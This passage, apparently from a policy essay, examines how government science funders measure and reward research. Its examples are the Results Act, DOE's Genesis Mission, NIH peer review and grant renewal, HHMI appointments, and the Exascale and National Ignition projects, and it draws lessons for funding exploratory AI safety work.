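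Other officials described real effects on management. The NSF said that the Act had connected its strategic plan to individual programmes and helped it notice problems. Its researchers, who used to spend as little time as possible on reports to the agency, had started to submit them promptly because they wanted their projects to be visible. Participants in the study worried that these reports would become self-serving. One representative at the workshop estimated unofficially that some middle- and high-level officials spent a quarter to a third of their time on compliance.

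Grades can influence research decisions. The Department of Defense had about 400 technology objectives, each with a date and an expected benefit, and panels made up mostly of outside experts graded them green, yellow or red. In one year 96 percent were green. One panel gave a medical protection project a red grade for poor technical assumptions, and the organisation responsible changed its approach in response. Reviewers gave a yellow grade to a project on detecting chemicals by laser, partly because its written objective did not match what the researchers were doing. But the department had set up this system before Congress passed the Act, so its effects are not evidence that the Act changed anything.

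Large cuts to the same department's basic research budget between 1993 and 1998 reduced the number of graduate students universities could support with its grants, but its reports under the Act did not record this fall. By the study's count, the department was then paying for 42 percent of university research in computer science.

This testimony does not establish whether money moved from basic to applied research. The 2001 study was designed to describe the agencies' new procedures, and its sources were mainly the officials who had to follow them and the staff who read the results. A real test would compare spending on the two kinds of research before and after the Act, and separate the Act's effects from those of other changes, such as the end of the Cold War. The bias that the National Academies warned of in 1999 is plausible, but the early record is not enough to confirm it or rule it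 out.

### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a current example of how a government justifies spending on AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The department is building a platform to give researchers access to supercomputers, government datasets and AI models made for scientific work. The mission can show what officials report about a state programme of AI for science, but it is not evidence that such reporting displaces safety research, which was not among its purposes.

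The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created the programme, set deadlines counted in days from 24 November 2025.

| Requirement | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges | 23 January 2026 | Department published 26 challenges on 12 February |
| Identify available computing resources | 22 February | Order did not require publication |
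| Identify first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely | 24 March | Order did not require publication |
| Review robotic laboratories | 22 July | Order did not require publication |
| Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | 21 August | Department showed a video on 22 July |
| Report to the president | 24 November | Department published a fact sheet on 24 November |

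The department probably sent its list of challenges on time, because the order gave the White House another 30 days to review and expand it. Outsiders have less evidence about the next three items. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the director of Genesis, said in February that teams were on track for the coming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

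The Energy Department demonstrated the platform a month early, but it used a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the video showed a single sign-on for all users, access to advanced AI models and tools for building scientific workflows. None of these features was specific to one of the 26 challenges. Whether the department met the deadline therefore depends on how strictly one reads the order, which required it only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability.

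All the deadlines were for documents or a demonstration, not a scientific discovery. That is consistent with the National Academies' advice about basic research, but it also made the deadlines easier to meet. The yearly report to the president has six headings, including the state of the platform, the number and training of its users, and partnerships with companies. Only one heading covers research results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". No heading is devoted to the safety or reliability of the AI models.

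#### Challenges and measures

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* already sets numerical targets for some of its 26 challenges. The targets for nuclear power are to at least double the speed of reactor projects and to cut operating costs by more than half. The challenge on discovering quantum algorithms has no such target. The document describes the number of possible operations as huge and the search as highly counter-intuitive for human researchers. This difference in targets is what one would expect from the 1999 report, since officials can more easily set a target for a reactor's operating costs than for a discovery nobody has made.

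Gil gave Congress four measures for the programme as a whole in December 2025, as reported by Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*:

- AI computing capacity, in flops (the number of arithmetic operations that the computers can do each second)
- the size of datasets and how ready they are for use with AI
- the problem-solving capacity of the AI models
- whether scientists are adopting the models

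Computing capacity, problems solved and adoption by scientists do not directly measure the productivity of American science. Computing capacity is the easiest to report, but it is only an input to research, and the department can increase it by buying more chips. Solving problems is closer to the goal, although someone has to choose the problems. Adoption at least depends on people outside the programme's management, but scientists might use a model because their funder expects it, or because it saves them time on work that was not worth doing.

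After a year, the Department of Energy was mainly reporting figures that were even easier to count. The summary of achievements in its *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in tools and computing resources from partners, a first supercomputer and an increase from 26 to 33 challenges. It doesn't report how many scientists had adopted the models or how well the models solved problems. The document was publicity for a programme that had only just awarded most of its grants, so many discoveries could not fairly be expected. But busy legislators are likely to see figures like these first.

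#### The money

The executive order committed no money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in awards, which appeared to include AI projects it had already planned, since it had opened some of them to applicants in 2024. In March 2026 it offered another $293 million for teams working on the challenges, and it received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that the department announced $159 million for larger projects in October. By November about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the wider initiative, and companies and other partners had pledged $2.5 billion, much of it in computing and access to models.

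Both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request for $1.2 billion in the 2027 budget for a new office of AI and quantum technology that would support Genesis, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, but Congress had not yet passed a final budget. Gil had spent months giving legislators details and demonstrations. A programme with plenty of visible results can therefore still have trouble getting money from a legislature.

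Some of the spending may also be existing research under a new name. The Institute for Progress, a science policy think tank, found in mid-2026 that the challenges drew largely on existing projects at the national laboratories and that most of the money came from the department's regular budget. There was a similar problem in the early years of the Results Act, when it was hard to tell new priorities from relabelled old ones. Other science may also have lost money, though Gil has disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

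#### The case for more numbers

The Institute for Progress thinks Genesis's goals should be more quantifiable. The executive order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, but the institute points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while Genesis has 26. It recommends choosing a handful of challenges and stating what each should achieve. If the purpose is cheaper electricity or nuclear cleanup, for example, the department should say how much cheaper. Congress could then decide whether the programme deserved more money, ask for progress reports and hold the department to its promises.

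Such targets would be clearly better than flops, because they describe benefits the public would notice. They would also make failure visible, whereas a department with 26 broad challenges can nearly always find some success to report. The institute expects resistance to a shorter list, since some national laboratories would lose out and their representatives in Congress might object.

The department might choose the challenges that are easiest to quantify, although the institute advises it to keep paying for basic research and for ideas from individual laboratories. The institute notes that the department's small, early investments contributed to the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the protein-structure model AlphaFold. But it also argues that the growing federal deficit puts pressure on new programmes to offer "clear and compelling outcomes". Under that pressure, the department could easily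 follow the advice about numbers and neglect the advice about basic research, particularly if Congress asked only about the numbers.

A state programme for AI safety would face the same choice. It could promise Congress that models would refuse a higher share of harmful requests by a certain date, which would be easy to explain and check. To protect its exploratory work, it would need another kind of justification that legislators would accept, and expert review is the main candidate.

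### The limits of expert review

The National Academies tested expert review by asking international panels to assess the standing of US research in mathematics, immunology, and materials science and engineering. The panels were faster and cheaper than methods that relied entirely on collecting statistics, and their judgements agreed well with the statistics. But these are large fields in which researchers publish most of their work, so it is relatively easy to find qualified reviewers with no stake in a programme.

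The National Academies insist that reviewers be both expert in the subject and professionally independent of the programme. Congress and OMB wanted more evidence that personal connections did not influence reviewers, and the 2001 study called this concern legitimate. To guard against such influence, the Department of Defense requires two-thirds of each panel to come from outside the department and replaces a third of the members at each review. The Department of Energy does not rely on reviews by the contractors that run its laboratories, because a good review helps to justify their pay.

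Reviewers who are independent of the programme can still be biased. They tend to have some loyalty to their field, so a panel of interpretability researchers might be slow to tell a legislature that interpretability was not worth funding. Department of Energy officials also considered peer review inherently conservative, and thought managers needed the freedom to support riskier research. Experts could therefore judge a strange new approach to alignment harshly even if no score were required.

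Frontier AI has fewer independent experts. Many of the people who best understand how to train the largest models work for a few companies, some of which have a stake in the state's programmes. The Institute for Progress reported that by mid-2026 at least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia, had signed agreements with the Department of Energy over Genesis. Academic researchers have fewer such ties, but they may lack experience with models that large.

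Secrecy would further reduce the supply of independent reviewers. If a government classified its most advanced models, reviewers would need security clearance, and many of the qualified people who already had it would be working for the programme or its contractors. Governments can still arrange outside reviews of large projects, as the Department of Energy did for its laser-fusion ignition campaign and its Exascale Computing Project for supercomputers. But the same few cleared reviewers may have to assess a programme repeatedly, and other scientists cannot check their conclusions. Legislators would receive those conclusions in classified briefings and would have few independent experts to ask for a second opinion.

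Leadership would be the hardest of the three criteria to judge in a secret AI programme. The National Academies' method depends on foreign experts, whom a government would be reluctant to admit, and on comparison with the best work elsewhere. If rival governments and companies also kept their research secret, even a well-qualified panel could not tell whether the programme was ahead of them or repeating their work.

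## How proposals are chosen and grants renewed

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi, of the University of Utah, asked the NIH to pay for three projects in one application. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier research. In the third, he wanted to change a chosen gene in mammalian cells by adding DNA that would find its matching sequence in the genome. The reviewers unanimously thought this had almost no chance of working and recommended dropping it. The NIH funded the application anyway, and Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. If the project had failed, he would have lost his funding. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and the review of his renewal application began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques behind "knockout" mice, in which scientists have disabled a particular gene.

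Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, tell Capecchi's story and then ask whether it is typical. Reviewers also warn against many projects that would have failed, and few people write about those. The NIH gave Capecchi the money and did not enforce the reviewers' advice, but a more cautious scientist would probably have followed it.

### From proposal to score

The NIH's main grant, the R01, pays for a single project, usually for three to five years. A panel of volunteer scientists from related fields reviews each application. *NIH Peer Review* describes a system in which the panel considers the importance of the question, the soundness of the method, the novelty of the idea, the skills of the team and the suitability of the institution. Three members usually present the application with their initial scores. After a discussion, every member submits a final score anonymously.

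The NIH averages the reviewers' scores and converts the average into a percentile, which ranks the application against others from the same review group. Staff outside the group then fund applications in percentile order until their budget runs out, with rare exceptions. The last percentile they can afford is called the payline. In January 2025 the NIH regrouped the review criteria under three headings, one of which covers rigour and feasibility.

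Expert review can therefore produce a performance metric of its own. The panel may argue at length about a proposal, but the ranking uses only its average score. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). A solid proposal gets 2, 2 and 3, and a strange one gets 1, 1 and 6. Two of the three reviewers prefer the strange proposal, but it ranks lower because its average is 2.67, against 2.33 for the solid one. Carson and colleagues (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging puts novel ideas at a disadvantage because reviewers rarely agree about them. In their experiment, active biomedical researchers chose between proposals with different sets of scores, and tended to favour those that had divided reviewers.

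A single low score hurts a proposal's chances more when money is short. The NIH once funded about 60 percent of applications and now funds about 10 percent, according to Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with Mike Lauer, who ran the agency's external funding until 2025.

### How well reviewers judge

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Across 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. A panel of interpretability researchers might therefore be harsher on interpretability proposals than one would expect of people with some loyalty to their field.

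*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined research articles published in 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers varied more in impact and were more likely than other papers to end up among the most cited 1 percent. But they were less likely to be highly cited in their first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A funder that judged researchers by their recent citations would therefore undervalue this kind of work.

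Panels have skill in identifying productive research. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 R01 grants with the work that followed. Williams (2015) reported in *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success* that the best-scored grants led to the most papers, citations and patents. Scientists at famous universities might have produced better work whatever the panel thought, so Li and Agha looked for peer review's "value-added" (*Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated text of the study). After they allowed for each applicant's record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse was still associated with 15 percent fewer citations.

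Li and Agha could follow only grants that the NIH had funded. Their result is good evidence that panels can rank fairly strong proposals, but it cannot show how many excellent proposals the panels rejected. Panels could be good at predicting ordinary success and still be poor at recognising unusual ideas.

### Preliminary data and renewal

Applicants can reassure a panel by showing that part of the research already works. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni, in a 2023 Brookings paper, report that some scientists blame the emphasis on preliminary findings for the NIH's aversion to risk. *NIH Peer Review* says it is not unusual for applicants to have completed two of their three aims before they apply. The grant then works more like a prize for finished research, and the recipient uses the money to prepare the next application.

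Established laboratories can produce preliminary data because they already have a grant to draw on. Newcomers find it harder. Between 1965 and 2005, the average time from a scientist's doctorate to a first R01 rose from 7.25 to 12.8 years, although part of the increase may be because scientists have more to learn. For exploratory safety work, a demand for preliminary data would favour people who already had access to large models and chips, often employees of the leading companies.

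A project grant also requires the researcher to define deliverables in advance. According to Azoulay and colleagues, NIH-funded scientists would risk their careers by spending the money on a substantially different project. Many also depend on grants for their own salaries, so if a renewal fails, they can lose income as well as a line of research.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested whether renewal punishes risk, using more than 100,000 cycles of R01 grants from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways:

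- whether the results were extreme
- whether the work was disruptive
- whether it departed from the investigator's earlier research
- whether it stood out from the rest of the field

On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the gap remained when the study controlled for the investigator, the institution and the grant. The gap was larger for new investigators.

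This is the most direct evidence that a state funder's procedures discourage exploration, but it covers only projects that had already won a grant. In a 2023 proposal for Brookings, Azoulay suggested using the NIH's records of all applications to test whether initial applications face the same penalty. Panels may not account for the whole gap, since a researcher who has changed subject may prefer to apply for a new grant.

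Research can also be risky but easy to measure. A new method of training models could be very risky and still end in a benchmark score, so a panel that disliked risk would hold back some capability research too. Unless exploratory proposals look riskier to reviewers, the penalty for risk doesn't support the claim that states favour measurable safety work. Exploratory proposals probably do look riskier, because applicants can promise less.

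### Manso's model of exploration

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Manso worked out how to reward people for trying something that will probably fail. Unlike the multitask model, Manso's covers more than one period, so a researcher can use what they learn in one period to do better in the next.

A researcher works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. A conventional method succeeds with a known probability, *p*. A new method has a lower expected chance of success at first, *e*, but one success with it would raise the estimate to *q*, which is higher than *p*:

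*e* < *p* < *q*

To explore, the researcher tries the new method in the first period, keeps it after a success and returns to the conventional method after a failure. The expected number of successes is

*e* + *e*·*q* + (1 − *e*)·*p*

Using the conventional method twice gives 2*p*. Exploration is therefore better when

*e* > *p* / (1 + *q* − *p*)

Suppose that the conventional method works half the time, and the new method is equally likely to work 80 percent of the time or not at all. Then *p* is 0.5, *e* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.8. The new method is barely worth trying, because *e* is slightly above the threshold of 0.38. The table extends these invented numbers to other funding arrangements.

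| Funding | Expected successes with the conventional method | Expected successes if the researcher tries the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Two periods | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Three periods | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Two periods, but funding stops after a failure in the first | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Longer funding gives the researcher more time to use a good method after finding it. If funding stops after an early failure, the advantage shifts to the conventional method, even though the grant could still last two periods, so a researcher who simply wants as many successes as possible would choose that method.

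In Manso's full model, the researcher can also do nothing, and the funder sees only successes and failures. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It rewards later success instead, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is radical enough, the contract may also pay for an early failure, which can be better evidence of exploration than two successes.

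The funder also has to be able to make a long-term commitment. For conventional work, a series of one-period contracts works as well as a long one. For exploration, short contracts cost more, and they fail completely if the new method requires enough extra effort. Rewarding early success would push the researcher towards the conventional method, while rewarding early failure would encourage idleness. Agencies that depend on a yearly vote in the legislature may struggle to make convincing long-term promises.

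In the model, job security does not always help. The threat of losing a grant discourages idleness as well as exploration, so its overall effect depends on whether researchers are more tempted to idle or to explore. Researchers also need timely feedback on whether an idea is working so they can decide whether to continue.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the main prediction with a laboratory game in which people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Players whose pay depended only on profits in the second half of the game explored more and were more likely to find a good new strategy.

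A lemonade stand's success can be measured by its profits, and the funder in Manso's model can always recognise a success. But someone funding alignment theory may still not know after ten years whether it succeeded. Such a funder could easily stop punishing failure, but would struggle to reward long-run success without expert review.

### The Howard Hughes study

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, funds biomedical scientists much as Manso's model recommends. It appoints people instead of approving projects, so its investigators can drop an idea and start another without asking permission. Appointments last five years, and the institute usually renews them at least once. Reviewers give detailed feedback. Investigators who lose their appointment receive money for two more years, which gives them time to find another funder without closing their laboratory.

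*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The typical NIH grant at the time lasted three years.

HHMI does not choose people at random, so the study corrected for differences between the groups in two ways. It estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier career, and gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists who had resembled future appointees. It then compared how much each group had changed:

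effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (NIH after − NIH before)

This removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time. Before the appointments, the two groups' output of highly cited papers had followed similar trends.

The HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96 percent more papers in the most cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. Since their total output rose by a similar proportion, the increase in these failures is weaker evidence of risk-taking than the increase in highly cited papers. But their choice of subjects also changed. They used more novel keywords than the NIH group, changed their keywords more after appointment, and were cited in a wider range of journals.

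The timing of the effect is a problem for anyone who has to report results every year. For three years after appointment, the two groups produced similar numbers of highly cited papers, and the NIH group may have been slightly ahead. The HHMI investigators began to produce more only after four or five years. An official who compared the programmes at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that HHMI's extra freedom had achieved nothing.

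The study cannot establish which part of the HHMI package was responsible. HHMI awards are larger as well as longer, and more money buys more staff and equipment. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige, which could attract citations regardless of the quality of the work. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested the effect of prestige on papers that scientists had published before their appointment, since HHMI money could not have improved those papers. Citations to them rose only slightly and briefly, so prestige probably explains little of the result.

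Selection is harder to rule out, because HHMI looks for people it thinks are about to do something important, and it may see signs of this that aren't recorded in any database. Even if the whole effect is real, it was found in a small group of exceptional scientists. Azoulay and colleagues caution that it might not hold for everyone who applies for grants, and that nobody knows what it would cost to run such a programme on a much larger scale.

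### Longer and larger grants

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of a grant's length and its size by asking 4,175 American professors about hypothetical grants. Each professor considered a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with both figures set at random. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make, from five options such as taking on riskier projects or working faster.

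Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed. They did not make professors more willing to take risks on average, but they did make those with tenure (a permanent post) more willing. Myers told Nature that people on one- or two-year contracts have to perform in the next year or two, so it matters little to them whether a grant lasts five years or ten. Many AI safety researchers are young and on short contracts, so a longer grant might not change their plans much unless it came with a longer contract.

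Other research connects job security with novelty. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics. *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (Meier, 2025) reports that after tenure they often published less but had more novel ideas. People with tenure are also older and better established, which could explain some of the change.

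Larger grants encouraged professors to expand existing projects, and there was weaker evidence that they discouraged new directions. That makes it less likely that money alone led HHMI investigators to change subject. But making a grant 15 to 30 percent larger or longer would change the share of professors choosing any given option by only one or two percentage points.

The survey relied on what people said they would do, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed it. The hypothetical grants also lacked some of the restrictions that matter most in Manso's model. Professors could spend the money on any research project and were not told of any renewal review. On those terms, 53 percent chose riskier projects as one of their two main changes. Myers and Tham give good reason to doubt that a few extra years will transform research, but they did not test freedom to change projects or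 tolerance of failure.

On average, professors would give up only about $57,000 of a grant worth roughly $780,000 to extend it by a year. An agency that offered longer but smaller grants might therefore attract different applicants, particularly people whose research needs little equipment. In AI safety, that could mean more theorists and fewer people who need to run experiments on large models.

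Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a series of short grants can do the same job as a long one. Its author could not think of a long project that reviewers couldn't assess along the way, and notes that the Apollo programme was demonstrating rockets within two years. Apollo had a clear goal, which exploratory research often lacks. But Nintil suggests that theorists could present failed approaches at their reviews. If reviewers really accepted those as progress, a researcher on a short grant would have much less reason to avoid risky work, and the grant's length would matter less.

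### Lotteries

Some funders use a partial lottery, in which a panel rejects weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. An unusual proposal then only needs to be good enough to enter the draw, so one sceptical reviewer is less likely to keep it from being funded. A lottery would do little for exploratory research if the panel still required preliminary data.

*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) discusses the advantages and pitfalls of lotteries but puts more emphasis on staged grants, which release money in steps. A funder could offer many small first grants with few conditions, then give more to the people who had learned something. Whether this encouraged exploration would depend on how the funder judged the first stage. If the funder required positive results, researchers would face the renewal problem after one year instead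 of three.

Lotteries can also serve as experiments. Only chance separates the winners of a fair draw from the losers, so a funder that followed both groups could measure what its grants achieved without the selection problem in the HHMI study. *NIH Peer Review* recommends randomised trials of funding rules more generally. The NIH could assign some review panels to a new procedure at random, leave the others unchanged and compare the research several years later.

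### What a state funder can choose

The NIH has tried several alternatives to its standard grant. Its Pioneer Award goes to people with bold ideas, and its MERIT Award extends funding for researchers whose renewal applications score exceptionally well.

| Grant | Length | What the funder chooses | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH R01 | 3 to 5 years | A project | A competitive renewal that is hard on failure |
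| NIH MERIT Award | Up to 5 extra years | A project with a top score | A return to ordinary renewal |
| NIH Pioneer Award | 5 years | A person | No renewal, so the scientist competes for ordinary grants |
| HHMI appointment | 5 years | A person | Usually at least one renewal, or two years of reduced funding |

The two NIH awards changed the length of the grant or the unit of funding, but changed little about how failure is treated. A Pioneer winner whose idea fails has to go before an ordinary panel after five years with few results to present. Azoulay and colleagues propose an "exploration grant" that would last perhaps ten years, with a review after five. It would put less weight on preliminary results and could be renewed.

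Of the three features, the treatment of failure has the strongest support, from both Manso's theory and the NIH's renewal records. Funding people instead of projects is promising, but the evidence comes mainly from HHMI, which changed all three at once. Grant length seems to matter less by itself, and to matter most for people with secure jobs.

Public institutions can also have these features. The NIH spends about a tenth of its budget on some 6,000 scientists in its own laboratories, and gives them long-term funding and considerable freedom so that they can do risky research. A state AI programme could employ exploratory safety researchers on similar terms. The NIH's in-house programme has made important discoveries, but *NIH Peer Review* notes that outsiders find it hard to evaluate because the agency reveals little about how it divides the money.

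Public funders face pressures that HHMI can ignore. They have to spread money across many institutions, including less famous ones, and defend their choices to legislators and interest groups. Backing a project looks more impersonal than backing a particular scientist. An agency that gave an alignment theorist ten years of funding with no fixed project would need a good answer when a legislator asked why it had chosen that person.

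## Where milestones work and where they mislead

The NIH usually waits for a grant to end before judging the work. The US Department of Energy manages its large projects more closely, using milestones, which are results promised by a set date. Further money or approval may depend on meeting them. People often propose the department as the home for a state AI project because it owns some of the world's fastest computers and runs the Genesis Mission. Among its earlier projects, the Exascale Computing Project exceeded its targets, while the National Ignition Campaign missed its main one by ten years.

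### The Exascale Computing Project

The US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project began in 2016, when nobody in the United States had an exascale computer, which can do at least 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) calculations a second. Most of the department's scientific programs then ran on ordinary processors instead of the GPUs that the new machines would rely on. *The Department of Energy Exascale Computing Project (ECP)* (Kothe, 2022) describes a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort by about 1,000 researchers to get the software ready and to support hardware research at six companies.

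The US Department of Energy's Exascale Computing Project defined success with four "key performance parameters", each with a minimum threshold. *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024) reports the final results.

| What the project measured | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 11 scientific applications | 6 improve at least 50-fold | 9 did |
| New abilities in 14 other applications | 5 of 10 in science and energy, and 2 of 4 in nuclear security, can run a set problem | 7 and 3 could |
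| Integration of 76 software products | 34 of 68 points | 55 points |
| Milestones for hardware companies | 214 of 267 | 267 |

A chart in the same presentation shows ten applications instead of nine for the first result. Either way, the project passed comfortably, and Diachin reported that it finished on time and under budget.

#### How one application earned its score

For each of the 11 applications in the first row, the project used a "figure of merit", the rate at which the program does useful scientific work. The target was 50 because the fastest machines available at the start ran at 10 to 20 petaflops, and an exascale machine would run at 1,000, about 50 times as fast as the best of them.

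WarpX, for example, simulates particle accelerators that use plasma, which could be much smaller than existing ones. It divides space into a grid and follows simulated particles through it in small steps of time. Siegel, Draeger and colleagues (2020), in *Early Application Results on Pre-exascale Architecture with Analysis of Performance Challenges and Projections*, give its figure of merit as

figure of merit = (α*N*c + β*N*p) × *N*t × *B* / time

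*N*c is the number of grid cells, *N*p the number of particles and *N*t the number of time steps. The weights α and β reflect how much computing each cell and each particle requires. *B* is a credit for algorithms that reach the same result with fewer cells or steps, and the project capped it at 5.

The team measured a baseline of about 2 × 10¹⁰ on an older supercomputer, so it needed 10¹² to pass. The test problem had at least 10¹¹ cells and 2 × 10¹¹ particles and ran for at least 100 steps. If both weights were 0.5 (an invented figure), each step of the smallest allowed problem would involve 1.5 × 10¹¹ units of work. To pass, the computer would have to finish 100 steps in 15 seconds with no credit for algorithms, or in 75 seconds with the maximum credit. WarpX eventually improved more than 500-fold.

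The rules left little room for gaming. A team with a faster method had to show that it was at least as accurate as the old one. Outside experts reviewed the formulas, which took two years to settle, and the project changed its targets in response to their criticism. It also gave no extra credit for improvements above 50-fold. Nine applications improved by between 70 and 3,467 times, with an average of about 656 and a median of 334. If the project had been judged by its average, one very large gain could have hidden several failures.

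#### Tracking progress

Managers followed each application's figure of merit on a dashboard, and outside experts reviewed the teams every year. From June 2022 the project recorded each month which applications had met their target. After a successful run, a team wrote up its evidence, an outside expert reviewed it, the team replied and a federal official gave final approval. The whole process took between 4 and 13 weeks. The project also had thousands of smaller milestones, and the teams had delivered 2,561 of them by November 2021.

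Kothe, who directed the project, argued that the right milestones create urgency, force people to talk when work is going badly and bring decisions forward "before it's too late". He also thought that managing research this way could improve the breadth and depth of its scientific results. He was judging his own project, but the figures offer some support for his view. Most of the early gains came from new algorithms and data structures, so teams had done more than move old programs to new machines. The figure of merit set how fast their programs had to run, but teams could choose how to reach that speed.

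The project did not use this measure everywhere. Many of the 14 applications in the second row had started as prototypes, with no meaningful baseline to improve on. Siegel and colleagues explain that the managers therefore asked only whether each application could run its chosen problem by the end of the project. The project had a numerical target for nearly everything, but its managers still had to accept that some work was too immature for the main metric.

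The threshold was also low, since only six of the 11 applications had to succeed. If each had an independent 60 percent chance of success, at least six would succeed about 75 percent of the time, but all 11 would succeed less than half of 1 percent of the time. The real applications were not independent, since every successful one in the department's Office of Science ran on the same computer, Frontier. But the project could have met its threshold even if several applications had failed, so a well-understood route does not entirely explain its success.

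### The National Ignition Campaign

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a laser the size of a stadium. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small gold cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule, and the rest collapses inwards, squeezing the hydrogen fuel inside until its atoms fuse. In the campaign, ignition meant getting at least as much energy from fusion as the laser delivered. The government wanted ignition mainly for research on nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer explodes in tests.

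GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how ignition became a managed project. In 2004 Congress told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to control the project's cost and schedule. In 2005 the NNSA set up an ignition campaign, and JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, found that ignition by the end of the 2010 financial year was unlikely. By 2010 the campaign's completion date had slipped by a year, to 30 September 2012, and its cost had grown from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion.

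GAO blamed weak management and asked for tighter control. Some of its examples concerned ordinary construction work. For instance, the NNSA had let the builders leave out concrete doors that protect staff from radiation, and passed the job to the campaign years later. GAO also criticised Livermore for waiting four years to set up the permanent committee of outside experts that JASON had recommended.

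#### Five milestones out of seven

Quintenz (2012), in *Inertial Fusion in NNSA*, listed the campaign's key milestones a few weeks after it ended.

| Milestone | Due | Completed by December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the facility for ignition experiments | January–March 2011 | Yes |
| Have the first measuring instruments ready | January–March 2011 | Yes |
| Begin full ignition experiments | July–September 2011 | Yes |
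| Run the first experiments to tune the fuel | July–September 2011 | Yes |
| Operate the laser at 1.8 megajoules | January–March 2012 | Yes |
| Show that fusion is starting to heat the fuel | April–June 2012 | No |
| Achieve ignition | July–September 2012 | No |

The campaign had completed five of its seven key milestones (71 percent) and was still a decade from its goal. Only the last two milestones tested the theory behind the campaign. The five it had completed concerned equipment or the start of experiments, so staff could meet them even if the theory was wrong.

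The campaign also had a performance score that would reach 1 when a capsule released a megajoule of fusion energy. By mid-2012 the score had risen about a hundredfold, to 0.1. This was two-thirds of the way to the goal in powers of ten, but no one could tell from the score how long the remaining tenfold increase would take.

#### The codes behind the schedule

The schedule relied on computer codes that simulated the implosion. After the deadline, NNSA official Christopher Deeney admitted that the campaign had assumed the codes were a good guide to ignition, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012). The codes had predicted that the existing designs would ignite, or at least come much closer than they did.

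One warning came about ten months before the deadline from Steven Koonin, the department's former under secretary for science. Physics Today reported his finding that the best experiments gave only 20 percent of the predicted energy, even after scientists had adjusted the codes to fit earlier results. Koonin had led the first of a series of outside reviews in October 2010.

*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the opinions of outside experts at a review held on 31 May, four months before the deadline. They praised the laser, the instruments and the staff, but there were problems with the physics. When the capsule collapsed faster than about 300 kilometres a second, material from its shell mixed with the fuel and reduced the energy released. The design needed 370 kilometres a second, and the codes had not predicted that mixing would start so early.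 Scientists also needed a correction of up to 60 percent to make the simulated X-rays match the capsule's behaviour, although a better model of the shell had just cut this to about 20 percent.

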